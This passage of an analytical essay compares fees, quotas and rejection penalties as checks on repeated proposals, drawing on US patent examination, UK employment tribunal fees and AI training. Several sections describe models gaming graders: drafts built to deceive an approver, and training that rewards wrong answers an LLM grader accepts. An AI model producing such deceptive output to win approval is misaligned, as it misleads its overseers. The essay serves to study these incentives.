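Frakes and Wasserman, both legal scholars, used freedom of information requests to get records of all 4.7 million applications filed from 1991 to 2010. They divided the applications into 37 technology groups and noted how often applicants in each group refiled at the start of the period. Refiling rates were high in software, medical instruments and genetics, and low in furniture and clothing.

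They also scored the office's finances each year by comparing the fees that existing patents would bring in with the net cost of examining the applications still waiting. The score improved in the early 1990s, then fell 23% between 1994 and 1995, another 30% by 2000, and another 39% by 2009. The backlog more than doubled in the second half of the 1990s and nearly tripled in the following decade.

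The study tests whether the grant rate in fields with persistent applicants rose, relative to other fields, when the office came under strain. Suppose the grant rate for furniture falls from 70% to 66% while the rate for software rises from 65% to 72%. Software goes from five points below furniture to six points above it, a relative rise of 11 points. Subtracting the change in furniture removes the effect of anything that affected all fields alike, such as a recession or a stricter director, and comparing software with its own past removes any lasting difference between the fields, such as better applications. The remaining rise comes from something that affected software more than furniture when the office most needed to save work.

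The actual relative rise was about 11 percentage points between 1994 and 1995, and it reached about 16 points by 2008. The average grant rate over the whole period was about 70%. These figures compare technologies whose rates of repeat filing differ by two standard deviations, so the difference between two typical fields would be smaller. By 2006, patents in the fields with more repeat filing had also gained about 1.3 claims each relative to the others.

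Several other results fit the theory. Repeat filing fell in the persistent fields relative to the rest, as expected if more grants left fewer applicants with a reason to refile. The effect was stronger for large companies, which refile more often than small ones. Frakes and Wasserman could also start their analysis in the mid-1980s when they measured strain by the backlog alone. The gap between fields then hardly changed for nearly ten years, until the backlog began to grow.

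There is less evidence on how the office might have done this. One former supervisor said that an office short of resources would try to grant patents sooner. An internal email from 2013 described training meant to help reduce requests for continued examination, and the slides told examiners to identify allowable material early. That instruction could have been pressure to approve doubtful claims, or just advice to find the good ones faster.

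### Other explanations for the rise

About two-thirds of the eventual rise appeared in a single year. In June 1995, the United States also began to count a patent's term from the filing date instead of the grant date. Refiling now used up part of the patent's life, which gave persistent applicants a new reason to settle sooner. Frakes and Wasserman added controls for this change and report that the pattern generally held. Still, the office's finances kept worsening for more than a decade, while the gap between fields grew only slowly after 1995. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office quickly reached the limit of how unequally it would treat different fields. This is possible, but a rise that followed the finances more closely would have been stronger evidence.

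The way the office counts decisions could also create part of the effect. Suppose examiners grant 60 of 100 applications, reject 40, and grant 20 of those on a second try. If the 40 return as continuing applications, the office counts 80 grants among 140 decisions, a rate of 57%. If they return through requests for continued examination, it counts 80 grants among 100 decisions, a rate of 80%, because a rejection followed by such a request doesn't count as a decision. A shift from continuing applications to these requests would therefore raise the measured rate most in fields with persistent applicants, even if examiners' judgements stayed the same. The requests became available only in 2000, so they cannot explain the jump in 1995, but they could inflate the later figures. Frakes and Wasserman also calculated grant rates that included the requests, though their main results use the office's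 own counts.

Two findings suggest that the gap isn't just due to better applications in the persistent fields. The gap remained after Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for how often later patents cited patents in each field, a rough measure of quality. It was also wider among technologies with more experienced examiners, who have more freedom to decide alone. Applications are assigned roughly at random within a unit, so better applications should have raised the grant rates of junior and senior examiners alike. This second check is indirect, because it compares technologies with different average levels of examiner experience, not individual examiners.

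Even if every rival explanation fails, the study shows only that workload influenced the decisions. It does not identify which patents were invalid, and some of the extra grants may have gone to applicants the office would previously have wrongly rejected. Still, I find the incentive hard to dispute, and the long flat period before the strain began makes coincidence less likely. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

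### Earning money by saying yes

*Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) proposes raising examination fees to cover the cost of examination and abolishing the fee for issuing a patent. It also proposes limiting repeat filings and giving examiners more time.

The fee proposal is meant to address a second reason the office has to approve applications. Fees fund the office, and many are due only if it grants a patent. Owners pay to have the patent issued and then pay *maintenance fees* at intervals to keep it in force, while issuing and maintaining a patent costs the office very little. The table uses the 2011 fees for a large company and that year's average examination cost of $3,594.

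| Outcome | Total fees | Fees minus examination cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected and abandoned | $1,090 | −$2,504 |
| Granted, never renewed | $2,600 | −$994 |
| Granted, renewed three times | $10,170 | +$6,576 |

In an earlier study, Frakes and Wasserman found that when the patent office was short of money, its grant rate rose most for the kinds of patent that brought in the most fees. They report that this effect is separate from the effect of repeat filing.

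A fee due before the decision gives the approver the same income whether it says yes or no, while a fee due on approval rewards saying yes. Suppose an office grants 70% of applications. It could charge everyone $3,500 in advance, or charge $1,400 in advance and $3,000 on approval. Both schedules raise an average of $3,500 per application, but under the second the office earns $3,000 more by saying yes. The second also deters weak applications less, because rejected applicants pay only $1,400. Journals that charge only for accepted papers have the same weakness. A deposit that the approver keeps after a rejection creates the opposite bias, because the approver earns money by saying no.

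The timing of maintenance fees can also give the patent office a reason to grant some patents quickly. An article in the National Law Review considers a continuing application filed nine years into the 20-year term. If examination takes 30 months, the second maintenance fee falls due when the patent has one year left. If it takes 18 months, two years remain, so the owner has more reason to pay and the office can expect more income.

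Frakes and Wasserman would keep maintenance fees, because the fees encourage owners to give up patents that are no longer worth the money, but they would stop using the income to pay for examination. In their 2015 article, they suggest that the government could return the income to applicants as a rebate or tax credit. If fewer owners then renewed their patents, the rebate would shrink without reducing the office's budget.

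Higher examination fees might keep out inventors with little money. Frakes and Wasserman reply that earlier studies found applicants responded only slightly to modest fee increases, and that preparing an application and seeing it through examination typically cost $6,500 to $10,000 in 2013, far more than the patent office's fees. Their reply is weaker if AI makes the legal work much cheaper, because the office's fees would then be a larger share of the cost of trying again.

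Full funding also would not guarantee enough examiners. USPTO (2026) expects patent fees of $4,473 million in fiscal year 2027, more than its planned patent spending of $4,304 million. But Sughrue's *USPTO Update Eleven Months into the New Administration* (2025) reports that the office had 8,516 examiners in March 2025, slightly fewer than the year before, after a federal hiring freeze and many departures. An office with too few examiners can still save work by approving applications, even when its fees cover its spending.

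Shortage of time probably also favours approval at the patent office because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who cannot write down a reason to reject it must grant it. Frakes and Wasserman put the average review at 19 hours. Promotion from a junior to a senior grade halves an examiner's time per application, and they found that grant rates rise by as much as 13% to 29% as examiners are promoted. Unlike the testers who grew tired of permission prompts within a session, these examiners have less time for each decision from the start. Giving them more time would help, but with the same number of examiners it would also lengthen the queue.

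### What a limit on retries would cost

Repeat filing has legitimate uses. Examiners make mistakes, and a second round lets an applicant answer an objection or narrow an overly broad claim. Drug and biotechnology companies often apply early in development, before they know which compound or delivery method will work, and later refine their claims to cover what does. Frakes and Wasserman note that commentators generally do not regard this as abuse.

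A limit would therefore block some good patents along with the bad ones. Suppose an examiner allows 80% of good applications and 10% of bad ones in each round, errors in different rounds are independent, and every rejected applicant tries again. The table shows how many of 100 good and 100 bad applications eventually succeed.

| Rounds allowed | Good applications granted | Bad applications granted |
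|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 96 | 19 |
| 3 | 99 | 27 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 |

The second round adds 16 approvals of good applications and nine of bad ones. The third adds only three good approvals and eight bad ones. In this example, allowing one retry keeps most of the benefit of repeat filing, and further rounds mainly help bad applications. The table ignores the fact that real applicants can change their claims between rounds. These changes may turn a bad application into a good one, so some late approvals are correct.

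Applicants also use repeat filing strategically. Frakes and Wasserman cite Mark Lemley and Kimberly Moore, who describe applicants collecting several patents on one invention, or rewriting their claims to cover technology that appeared after the original filing. A company that keeps an application open can wait to see what a competitor sells and then write a claim that covers it.

The filing figures are consistent with strategic use of continuations but don't show how much of it there is. The USPTO counted about 40,000 continuations in fiscal year 2010 and 122,800 in 2022, while applications that did not build on an earlier one grew by only about 25%. Most of the continuations followed a successful application, so attempts to correct mistaken rejections cannot account for most of the growth. Some applicants may have been refining claims to a product still in development, and others may have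 been targeting a rival's product.

The office tried to impose a limit in 2007, mainly because of its growing backlog. A federal court blocked the rule just before it was due to take effect. In 2009, an appeals panel held that the office could make rules of this kind but that its limit on continuing applications conflicted with patent law. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the office withdrew the rule before the court could decide. A firm limit may therefore need an act of Congress, whereas research funders can usually limit applications under their own rules.

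### The 2025 fees

The office can set fees, and it raised those for repeat filing on 19 January 2025. According to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO Announces Increase in Patent Fees for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the fee for a first request for continued examination rose from $1,360 to $1,500. Each later request for the same application now costs $2,860. The next table compares the total fees with the office's total costs at 2023 prices.

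| Requests so far | Office's cost | Fees from a large company | Fees from a small business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,110 | $1,500 | $600 |
| 2 | $5,368 | $4,360 | $1,744 |
| 3 | $7,626 | $7,220 | $2,888 |
| 4 | $9,884 | $10,080 | $4,032 |

A large company covers the cost of its requests only at the fourth, and a small business never does.

The office also now charges extra for late continuing applications. On top of the usual fees, a large company pays $2,700 if it files more than six years after the earliest filing date and $4,000 if it files more than nine years after. The office estimated that about one continuing application in five would incur the charge. The charge is due whether or not the office grants the patent, and it partly replaces maintenance fees that would fall due only after the patent expired. It therefore slightly reduces the office's dependence on approvals. The office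 still depends on them because a large company pays only $2,000 towards an initial examination that costs $6,165.

The office's aims are not entirely clear. According to JD Supra's *USPTO Announces New Fee Schedule for 2025*, the office said it wanted to match fees to costs, not to discourage requests for continued examination. But it also said in the fee rule that higher charges for later requests should reduce their number. Crouch (2024), in *USPTO Implements Substantial Fee Increases for 2025*, thought some of the changes were meant to alter applicants' behaviour.

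The new fees may push applicants toward the option that costs the patent office more. In the first six years, a large company saves $860 by filing a continuation ($2,000) instead of a second request for continued examination ($2,860). But the continuation costs the office $6,165 to examine and the request only $2,258, so after fees the office is almost $4,800 worse off. Some applicants will be put off because a continuation goes to the back of the queue. After six years, a late charge raises the price of a continuation to $4,700, making the request cheaper.

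Applicants can also avoid the late charge by filing sooner. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Establishes New Surcharge for Late Stage Continuation Applications* advises clients who foresee another application to file it before the six-year mark, without waiting for a decision on the first. The office could then receive applications that would have been unnecessary had the applicant waited for that decision. Some applicants have less control over the timing. Mondaq's *New Continuation Fee Among 2025 USPTO Changes Impacting Biotech* notes that a biotechnology application can spend 18 months in an international procedure and more than three years in US examination, so the office's own delays can push a legitimate follow-up past the limit.

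The European Patent Office ties its charges more closely to repetition. JD Supra's *USPTO Takes a Hint from European Practice in Addressing Late Continuation Concerns* explains that an applicant who splits a new application from a ten-year-old one must pay ten years of annual fees at once. There is also a fee that rises with each successive generation of split applications.

Experience suggests that moderate price increases do little. In 2013, the USPTO began to charge more for second and later requests for continued examination than for first ones. Such requests made up about 30% of the combined total of requests and utility applications (the ordinary kind of patent application) in fiscal year 2011 and 29% in 2018, so the office concluded that the higher price had hardly changed behaviour. The share fell to 23% by 2022, but other filings had grown by roughly 40%, largely because of continuations,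 which would have lowered the share to about 23% even if the number of requests had stayed the same.

Published figures do not yet show what effect the 2025 fees have had. Squires (2026), the office's director, told a congressional committee that new filings rose 2% to about 475,000 in fiscal year 2025. That total does not separate continuing applications from others. It also includes a rush to file before the fees took effect, which Stites & Harbison's *USPTO's New Continuation Fees Prompt Strategic Shifts and Raise Pendency Concerns* calls significant but does not quantify. Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, found that grant rates had hardly changed in two years. The backlog fell from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026, according to USPTO (2026), but the office had also begun making first decisions faster than new applications arrived.

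A count of requests for continued examination before and after the increase would also be misleading. Five weeks before the fees rose, the office ended a pilot programme that helped applicants avoid such requests, as MWZB's *USPTO Fee Patent Fee Increase from January 19, 2025* (2024) notes. The late charge is easier to test, because it begins at a fixed age. If continuing applications filed just before six years rise by as much as later ones fall, the charge has only changed when people file. If they rise by less, or not at all, it has deterred some filings altogether.

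## Fees, quotas and rejection penalties compared

The seven cases differ in who approves proposals and how repetition causes harm, so a remedy that works in one may fail in another.

| Case | Approver | Main harm | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | A model trained on human choices | Selection favours errors | Fewer candidates, lower scores for unusual answers | True value fell less, but the best number of candidates is hard to find |
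| Unit tests | Automatic tests | Errors accumulate on hard problems | A limit on tries, stronger tests | A low limit is best when wrong code does harm; stronger tests rejected 20% of passing patches on one benchmark |
| Permission prompts | The user | Attention runs out | A classifier in the user's place, with a limit on refusals | The classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, people 14% |
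| Open-source projects | Maintainers | Attention runs out | An end to rewards, a limit on open pull requests | Junk reports fell at curl but good ones multiplied; nobody has published figures on the limit's effect |
| Journals and conferences | Editors and reviewers | Attention runs out, and noisy review attracts weak papers | Submission fees | IJCAI's submissions rose 17% in the fee's first year, for unclear reasons |
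| Research grants | Funders' panels | Attention runs out | Limits on applicants with many rejections, caps on universities | EPSRC's proposals halved in two years; NERC's low-scoring proposals fell by nearly two-thirds |
| Patents | Examiners | Rejected applications return, which rewards approval | Higher fees for repeat requests | An increase in 2013 changed little; the effect of the 2025 increase is unknown |

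None of these cases involved a fee, a quota and a rejection penalty applied to the same proposals, but an invented example can show how the three would differ.

### One proposer with 1,000 drafts

A proposer has 1,000 drafts and can send them for free. Twenty are good and have a 60% chance of approval each, and the other 980 are bad and have a 5% chance each. Each approval is worth 100 to the proposer. Without a fee, quota or rejection penalty, the proposer sends every draft, and the approver approves 12 good drafts and 49 bad ones on average.

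Suppose first that the proposer knows which drafts are good. Sending a bad draft earns 5 on average and sending a good one earns 60, so any fee between 5 and 60 stops only the bad drafts from being sent, as in Tiokhin and colleagues' model of journals. The approver rejects 95% of the bad drafts and 40% of the good ones, so a rejection penalty has the same effect if it is between 5/0.95, or about 5.3, and 60/0.4, or 150. Under a quota of 20, the proposer sends only the 20 good drafts.

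If the proposer can't tell the drafts apart, each one has the same approval chance, 61 in 1,000, and is worth 6.1 on average. The proposer therefore submits every draft if the fee is below 6.1 and none if it is above. A rejection penalty has the same effect, with a threshold of about 6.5. Under a quota of 20, the proposer sends 20 drafts at random, and the approver accepts about one of them. That cuts the approver's work by 98%, but four in five accepted drafts are still bad.

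| Remedy | Approved if the proposer knows | Approved if the proposer cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 good, 49 bad | 12 good, 49 bad |
| Fee of 6 | 12 good, 0 bad | 12 good, 49 bad |
| Fee of 20 | 12 good, 0 bad | nothing |
| Rejection penalty of 6 | 12 good, 0 bad | 12 good, 49 bad |
| Rejection penalty of 20 | 12 good, 0 bad | nothing |
| Quota of 20 | 12 good, 0 bad | 0.2 good, 1.0 bad |

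A well-informed proposer who sends 20 good drafts pays 120 under a fee of 6 per draft and nothing under a quota. With a penalty of 6 per rejection, the proposer pays only 48, because the approver rejects eight of the drafts.

Setting each remedy also requires different information. The right fee or rejection penalty depends on the prize. If an approval were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a bad draft would earn 50 on average, and neither a fee of 20 nor a rejection penalty of 20 would deter the proposer from submitting it. The quota would work as before. A temporary ban also becomes a stronger deterrent as the prize grows, as in Azrieli's model. The right quota depends on how many good drafts the proposer has. With 40 good drafts instead of 20, a quota of 20 would keep out half of them, while a fee of 20 would let them all in. With only five good drafts, the proposer would fill the other 15 places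 with bad ones.

Most proposers have some idea which of their drafts are good but can't be sure. Suppose the proposer can run a check that passes 80% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones, with errors unrelated to the approver's. The 114 drafts that pass have an average approval chance of 12.7%, compared with 5.2% for the other 886. If the fee is between 5.2 and 12.7, the proposer therefore sends only the drafts that passed, and the approver accepts about ten good ones and five bad ones. At a fee of 20, this proposer would send nothing, although that fee was well inside the range that worked for a proposer with perfect knowledge.

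When sending is free, the proposer has no reason to run the check, because sending all 1,000 drafts earns 6,100 and holding any back earns less. With a fee of 10 per draft, sending everything loses money, but sending only the drafts that passed earns 310. With a quota of 20 drafts, the check raises expected earnings from 122 to 254. With either remedy, the proposer would pay something to find out which drafts are good, and that incentive could matter more than the direct reduction in drafts sent.

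### Bad drafts with a high approval chance

So far, the good drafts have also been the most likely to win approval. Suppose there are also ten bad drafts that each fool the approver 90% of the time. They might contain a fabricated result that reviewers can't check, or faulty code that the tests miss. The proposer knows every draft's approval chance.

| Remedy | Good drafts approved | Bad drafts approved |
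|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 58 |
| Fee of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Rejection penalty of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Quota of 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Fee of 70 | 0 | 9 |

A fee of 20 still removes the 980 ordinary bad drafts, which is a large improvement. But each deceptive draft earns 90 on average, so the proposer sends all ten. The quota does worse because the proposer fills ten places with deceptive drafts and has room for only half of the good ones. A fee of 70 is worse still, since it keeps out every good draft and none of the deceptive ones.

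Fees, quotas and rejection penalties all select drafts for their chance of approval rather than their quality. They make the proposer rank drafts by how likely the approver is to accept them and drop the lowest. This is best-of-n selection done by the proposer, and it has the same weakness as choosing answers by a reward model's score. A low fee or generous quota removes obviously bad drafts, but a high fee or tight quota leaves only the drafts most likely to be approved, some of which rank that high because the approver misjudges them.

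A rejection penalty costs least for the drafts that deceive best. At 20 per rejection, the average cost is 8 for a good draft and 2 for a deceptive one. A fee is the same for both, but it increases the deceptive draft's relative advantage. A deceptive draft earns one and a half times as much as a good one with no fee, and four times as much with a fee of 50 (40 against 10). The fee therefore gives a proposer who can choose what to produce next, as anyone with a capable AI system can, more reason to work on deceiving the approver.

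Deterring deceptive drafts requires a charge that depends on their true value, such as a penalty the proposer pays when a false approval is discovered later. With a fee of 20, a deceptive draft stops being worth sending when the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty exceeds about 78. If one false approval in ten is discovered, the penalty must exceed about 780, nearly eight times the prize. Proposers of good drafts would pay nothing extra as long as the later check was accurate. But someone has to discover the fault, and the proposer must still be reachable and able to pay.

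### Employment tribunal fees, 2013–2017

Britain's employment tribunals hear workers' claims against employers, such as for unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. Bringing a claim was free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced fees. A claimant filing alone paid £390 to take a simple claim to a hearing and £1,200 for a more complex one. The government wanted users to bear part of the cost of the tribunals and hoped to discourage weak claims.

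Claims fell by 66–70% after the fees were introduced and stayed down, according to *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended the fees. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* found that single claims dropped from about 54,000 in the year before the fees to about 18,000 in the first full year after their introduction, and estimated that an improving economy would have reduced them by only about 8%. *A Journey to Justice*, from the Oxford Department of Economics, reports that claims more than doubled within a year of the court striking down the fees. The fees clearly deterred people, and far more of them than the government had expected. Its more pessimistic forecast assumed that each £100 of fee would cut demand by 5%, or about a fifth for the £390 fee, but complaints of the kind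 that carried that fee fell by 69%.

The UK Supreme Court noted that the share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees began and the share of unsuccessful ones consistently higher. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the share that succeeded should have risen. Even the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. The Law Gazette, citing official statistics, reports that 11% of claims succeeded at a hearing in 2012/13 and 7% failed there, compared with 6% and 6% in late 2015. Most of the others ended in settlement or withdrawal.

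Together, these figures give a rough idea of who stayed away. Of every 100 claims before the fees, 11 won at a hearing and seven lost. After the fees, about 33 claims remained, and two won and two lost. If everyone who would have won had still filed a claim, 11 of the 33, or a third, would have succeeded.

Success at a hearing is an imperfect measure of a claim's strength. From May 2014, most claimants had to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before they could bring a claim. Strong disputes may have settled there, leaving weaker ones for the tribunals. But such settlements can't easily explain the earliest changes. Adams and Prassl report in *Vexatious Claims* that the share of claims struck out or dismissed rose from 15% to 25% in the year to spring 2014. They warn that the mix of claims and the economy were changing, so the figures do not establish how the fees affected the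 quality of claims. There is strong evidence that the fees failed to improve the success rate, but weaker evidence that they lowered it.

### Why strong claims disappeared

Every approval was worth the same in the example of 1,000 drafts, but tribunal awards vary enormously. A claimant compares the fee with the award multiplied by the chance of winning. Winners could normally get their fee back from the employer, so the fee resembled a deposit. However, only about half of winners received their award in full, and around a third received nothing.

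Suppose, a little generously, that two-thirds of winners collect both the award and the fee, and the rest collect neither. Someone with a 60% chance of winning £600 in unpaid wages would then gain £6 on average after paying a £390 fee, before counting any time spent on the case. Someone with a 10% chance of winning £20,000 would gain £213 on average after paying a £1,200 fee. The fee therefore discourages the first claim but not the second, even though the first is much more likely to succeed.

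Adams and Prassl used survey data on real awards to calculate how many successful cases would have been worth bringing under the fees, counting the value of claimants' time. At the average success rate for each type of claim, about 35% of the unfair dismissal cases and 51% of the wage cases would have had a negative expected return. Even if claimants had been 90% sure of winning, 46% of the wage cases would not have been worth bringing.

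The awards changed as this predicts. In successful race discrimination claims, the share of awards below £3,000 fell from 34% in 2012/13 to 8% in 2015/16, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. Employment judges reported that small claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay had fallen most.

Claimants also have trouble judging their own chances. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that employment law is complicated, that most claimants cannot get legal aid, and that the government had abolished a procedure for questioning the employer before claiming. The Ministry of Justice estimated that 3,000 to 8,000 people a year failed to settle their dispute and said they did not bring a claim because they could not afford the fee. By 2016, about 29% of claimants had their fees waived or reduced under a scheme for people with low incomes and few savings.

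Some judges reported that employers were also delaying negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the hearing fee. An employer facing a strong case might once have made a quick offer because it expected to lose, but it had less reason to offer anything if it thought the fee would make the worker give up.

According to Adams and Prassl, tribunal cases fell by 65% in the first year of the fees, but spending on the tribunals fell by only 18%, because much of their cost does not depend on the number of cases. Fees might save more work at a journal whose reviewers are unpaid volunteers, since each paper it doesn't receive saves several people's time.

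Tribunals may also have had few bad claims to deter. In 2012/13, they ordered claimants to pay costs for unreasonable behaviour in fewer than 4% of the claims that failed at a hearing. Many more claims were honest but weak. A crude fee mostly removes good proposals when most proposals deserve a hearing, but in the example of 1,000 drafts, 98% are bad, so the same fee has many bad ones to remove.

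A court also has duties that a journal does not. The judges unanimously held the fees unlawful because the fees effectively prevented some people from enforcing their rights, either because they could not afford to claim or because the fee made a small claim pointless. Workers who never claim can also benefit from the system, because employers who expect claims have a reason to obey the law. A fee that seems reasonable to the approver and the proposer can therefore be too high for everyone else.

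Tribunals already had a narrower tool, which lets a judge order a claimant to pay a deposit before continuing if the claim seems to have little chance of success. This saves less work than charging everyone a fee, because someone has to read the claim first, but claimants with strong claims don't have to pay.

Claims have stayed free since 2017, and their number is rising again. Single claims increased by 39% in 2025–26, and about 70,000 were open at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker than the headline of Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* suggests. The official statistics do not measure AI use, and the president of the tribunals in England and Wales said the judges' view that AI is making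 claims more complex was anecdotal. Since June, tribunals have been able to limit the documents and written arguments they consider in applications for interim relief, a kind of emergency order. This quota on length reduces reading without stopping anyone from applying.

### Charging an AI system that has no money

A human author pays a submission fee out of their own budget or their employer's, but an AI system has no budget, so the person or company running it pays. A fee can lead that operator to use the system less, but it affects which drafts the system submits only if the operator accounts for it in the system's training, its instructions or the software around it.

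Developers can impose a fee in points rather than money during reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's actions and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose each approval adds 100 points and each submission subtracts 20. Submitting an ordinary bad draft then loses 15 points on average and a good one gains 40, so training pushes the model towards submitting only good drafts.

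The deduction has to suit how well the model can already tell good drafts from bad ones. A model that cannot yet do this loses about 14 points per submission on average, so the quickest way to improve its score is to submit nothing. It then gets no more approvals or rejections to learn from. A developer could avoid this by starting with a deduction below 6.1 points and raising it as the model improves. The model's submission habits also depend on the prize and approver used in training, and may not suit a different approver later.

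A fixed budget of tries is simpler, because software can enforce it whatever the model has learned. It limits how many proposals the model submits but doesn't ensure that it picks good ones. A model with 20 tries and no ability to rank its drafts gets the same result as the ignorant proposer under a quota: about one approval, probably of a bad proposal. Training under a budget can reward better ranking, because a try used on a weak draft can't be used on a better one. All copies of the model working on the task must share one budget, or the system can get more tries by starting more copies.

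The third option, a rejection penalty, takes marks off for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models often state falsehoods confidently because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Under the usual marking, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that submits no patch scores the same as one that submits a wrong patch.

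They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This is the same arithmetic as the deposit for bug reports, with a reward of 1 and a deposit of t/(1 − t).

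Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers rarely outscores one that answers often only when the penalty is harsh. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can score best at every threshold by answering more often when the penalty is low. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration* and suggest testing for it by comparing a model's accuracy and errors across thresholds. They leave open whether existing models have it.

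The penalty falls on answers that the grader rejects, and these are not always the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues note that several of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes accept a bluff. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones. An answer's approval chance is then p + (1 − p)f, and answering pays when this exceeds t, which means when

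p > (t − f)/(1 − f).

If the grader accepts a quarter of wrong answers, a penalty meant to make answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence makes it worthwhile above 33%. If the grader accepts half of them, the same penalty deters no guesses. Raising the penalty can restore the intended threshold on average, but it does little about the wrong answers that the grader nearly always accepts. Training against such a grader rewards the model for producing more of those answers.

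### Many accounts and bundled proposals

A quota limits proposals per account, so a proposer can avoid it by opening more accounts. With 50 free accounts and a quota of 20 each, the proposer in the example can send all 1,000 drafts. A fee on every proposal adds up to the same total regardless of the number of accounts. So does a deposit forfeited on rejection, because the approver already holds the money. But if each account gets some free proposals, the proposer can reduce the total fee by opening more accounts.

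If the approver bans an account after its first rejection, the ban works as a rejection penalty equal to the price of a new account. The table shows how much an account must cost in the example to make sending ordinary bad drafts unprofitable.

| Rule | Price an account must exceed |
|---|---|
| Fee of 20 per draft | 0 |
| Ban after one rejection | 5.3 |
| Ban after three rejections | 15.8 |
| One-off quota of 20 | 100 |

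Accounts have to cost the most under the quota because each one allows 20 tries worth 5 each. If the quota renews every month, an account earns its holder 100 a month, so a one-time price of 100 no longer deters anyone who plans to stay. Where accounts are free, as they were for people reporting flaws to curl, neither a quota nor a ban can do much to stop a determined proposer.

The approver can make accounts harder to get without charging for them by tying each one to a verified identity, as research funders do when they accept applications through an employer. It can also make new accounts less useful than old ones, for example by giving more places to people with a record of approved work. Both approaches burden honest newcomers, who were most of the people reporting flaws to curl.

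Deceptive drafts can earn an account a better approval record than good drafts do, just as they can have a higher chance of approval. If accounts are banned after one rejection, an account that sends only good drafts averages 1.5 approvals before the ban, while one that sends only deceptive drafts averages nine. A rule that gives extra places to accounts with good records would therefore favour the deceptive account, unless someone later rechecks the approved work.

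Even strict identity checks do not limit the total number of proposals, because more real people can submit them, as seems to have happened at arXiv. An approver worried about volume needs either a cap on all proposals, such as curl's month of accepting no reports, or a fee that every participant pays.

Proposers can also combine proposals instead of splitting them. The tribunal fees explicitly allowed this. A group of more than 200 workers with the same simple complaint paid £2,340, less than £12 each, while a worker claiming alone paid £390. That was reasonable, because a tribunal can hear such claims together. But when Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, the team had to judge each one separately. A fee or quota applied per email would have treated all 45 as one proposal, so the approver has to base fees and quotas on what takes up its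 time.
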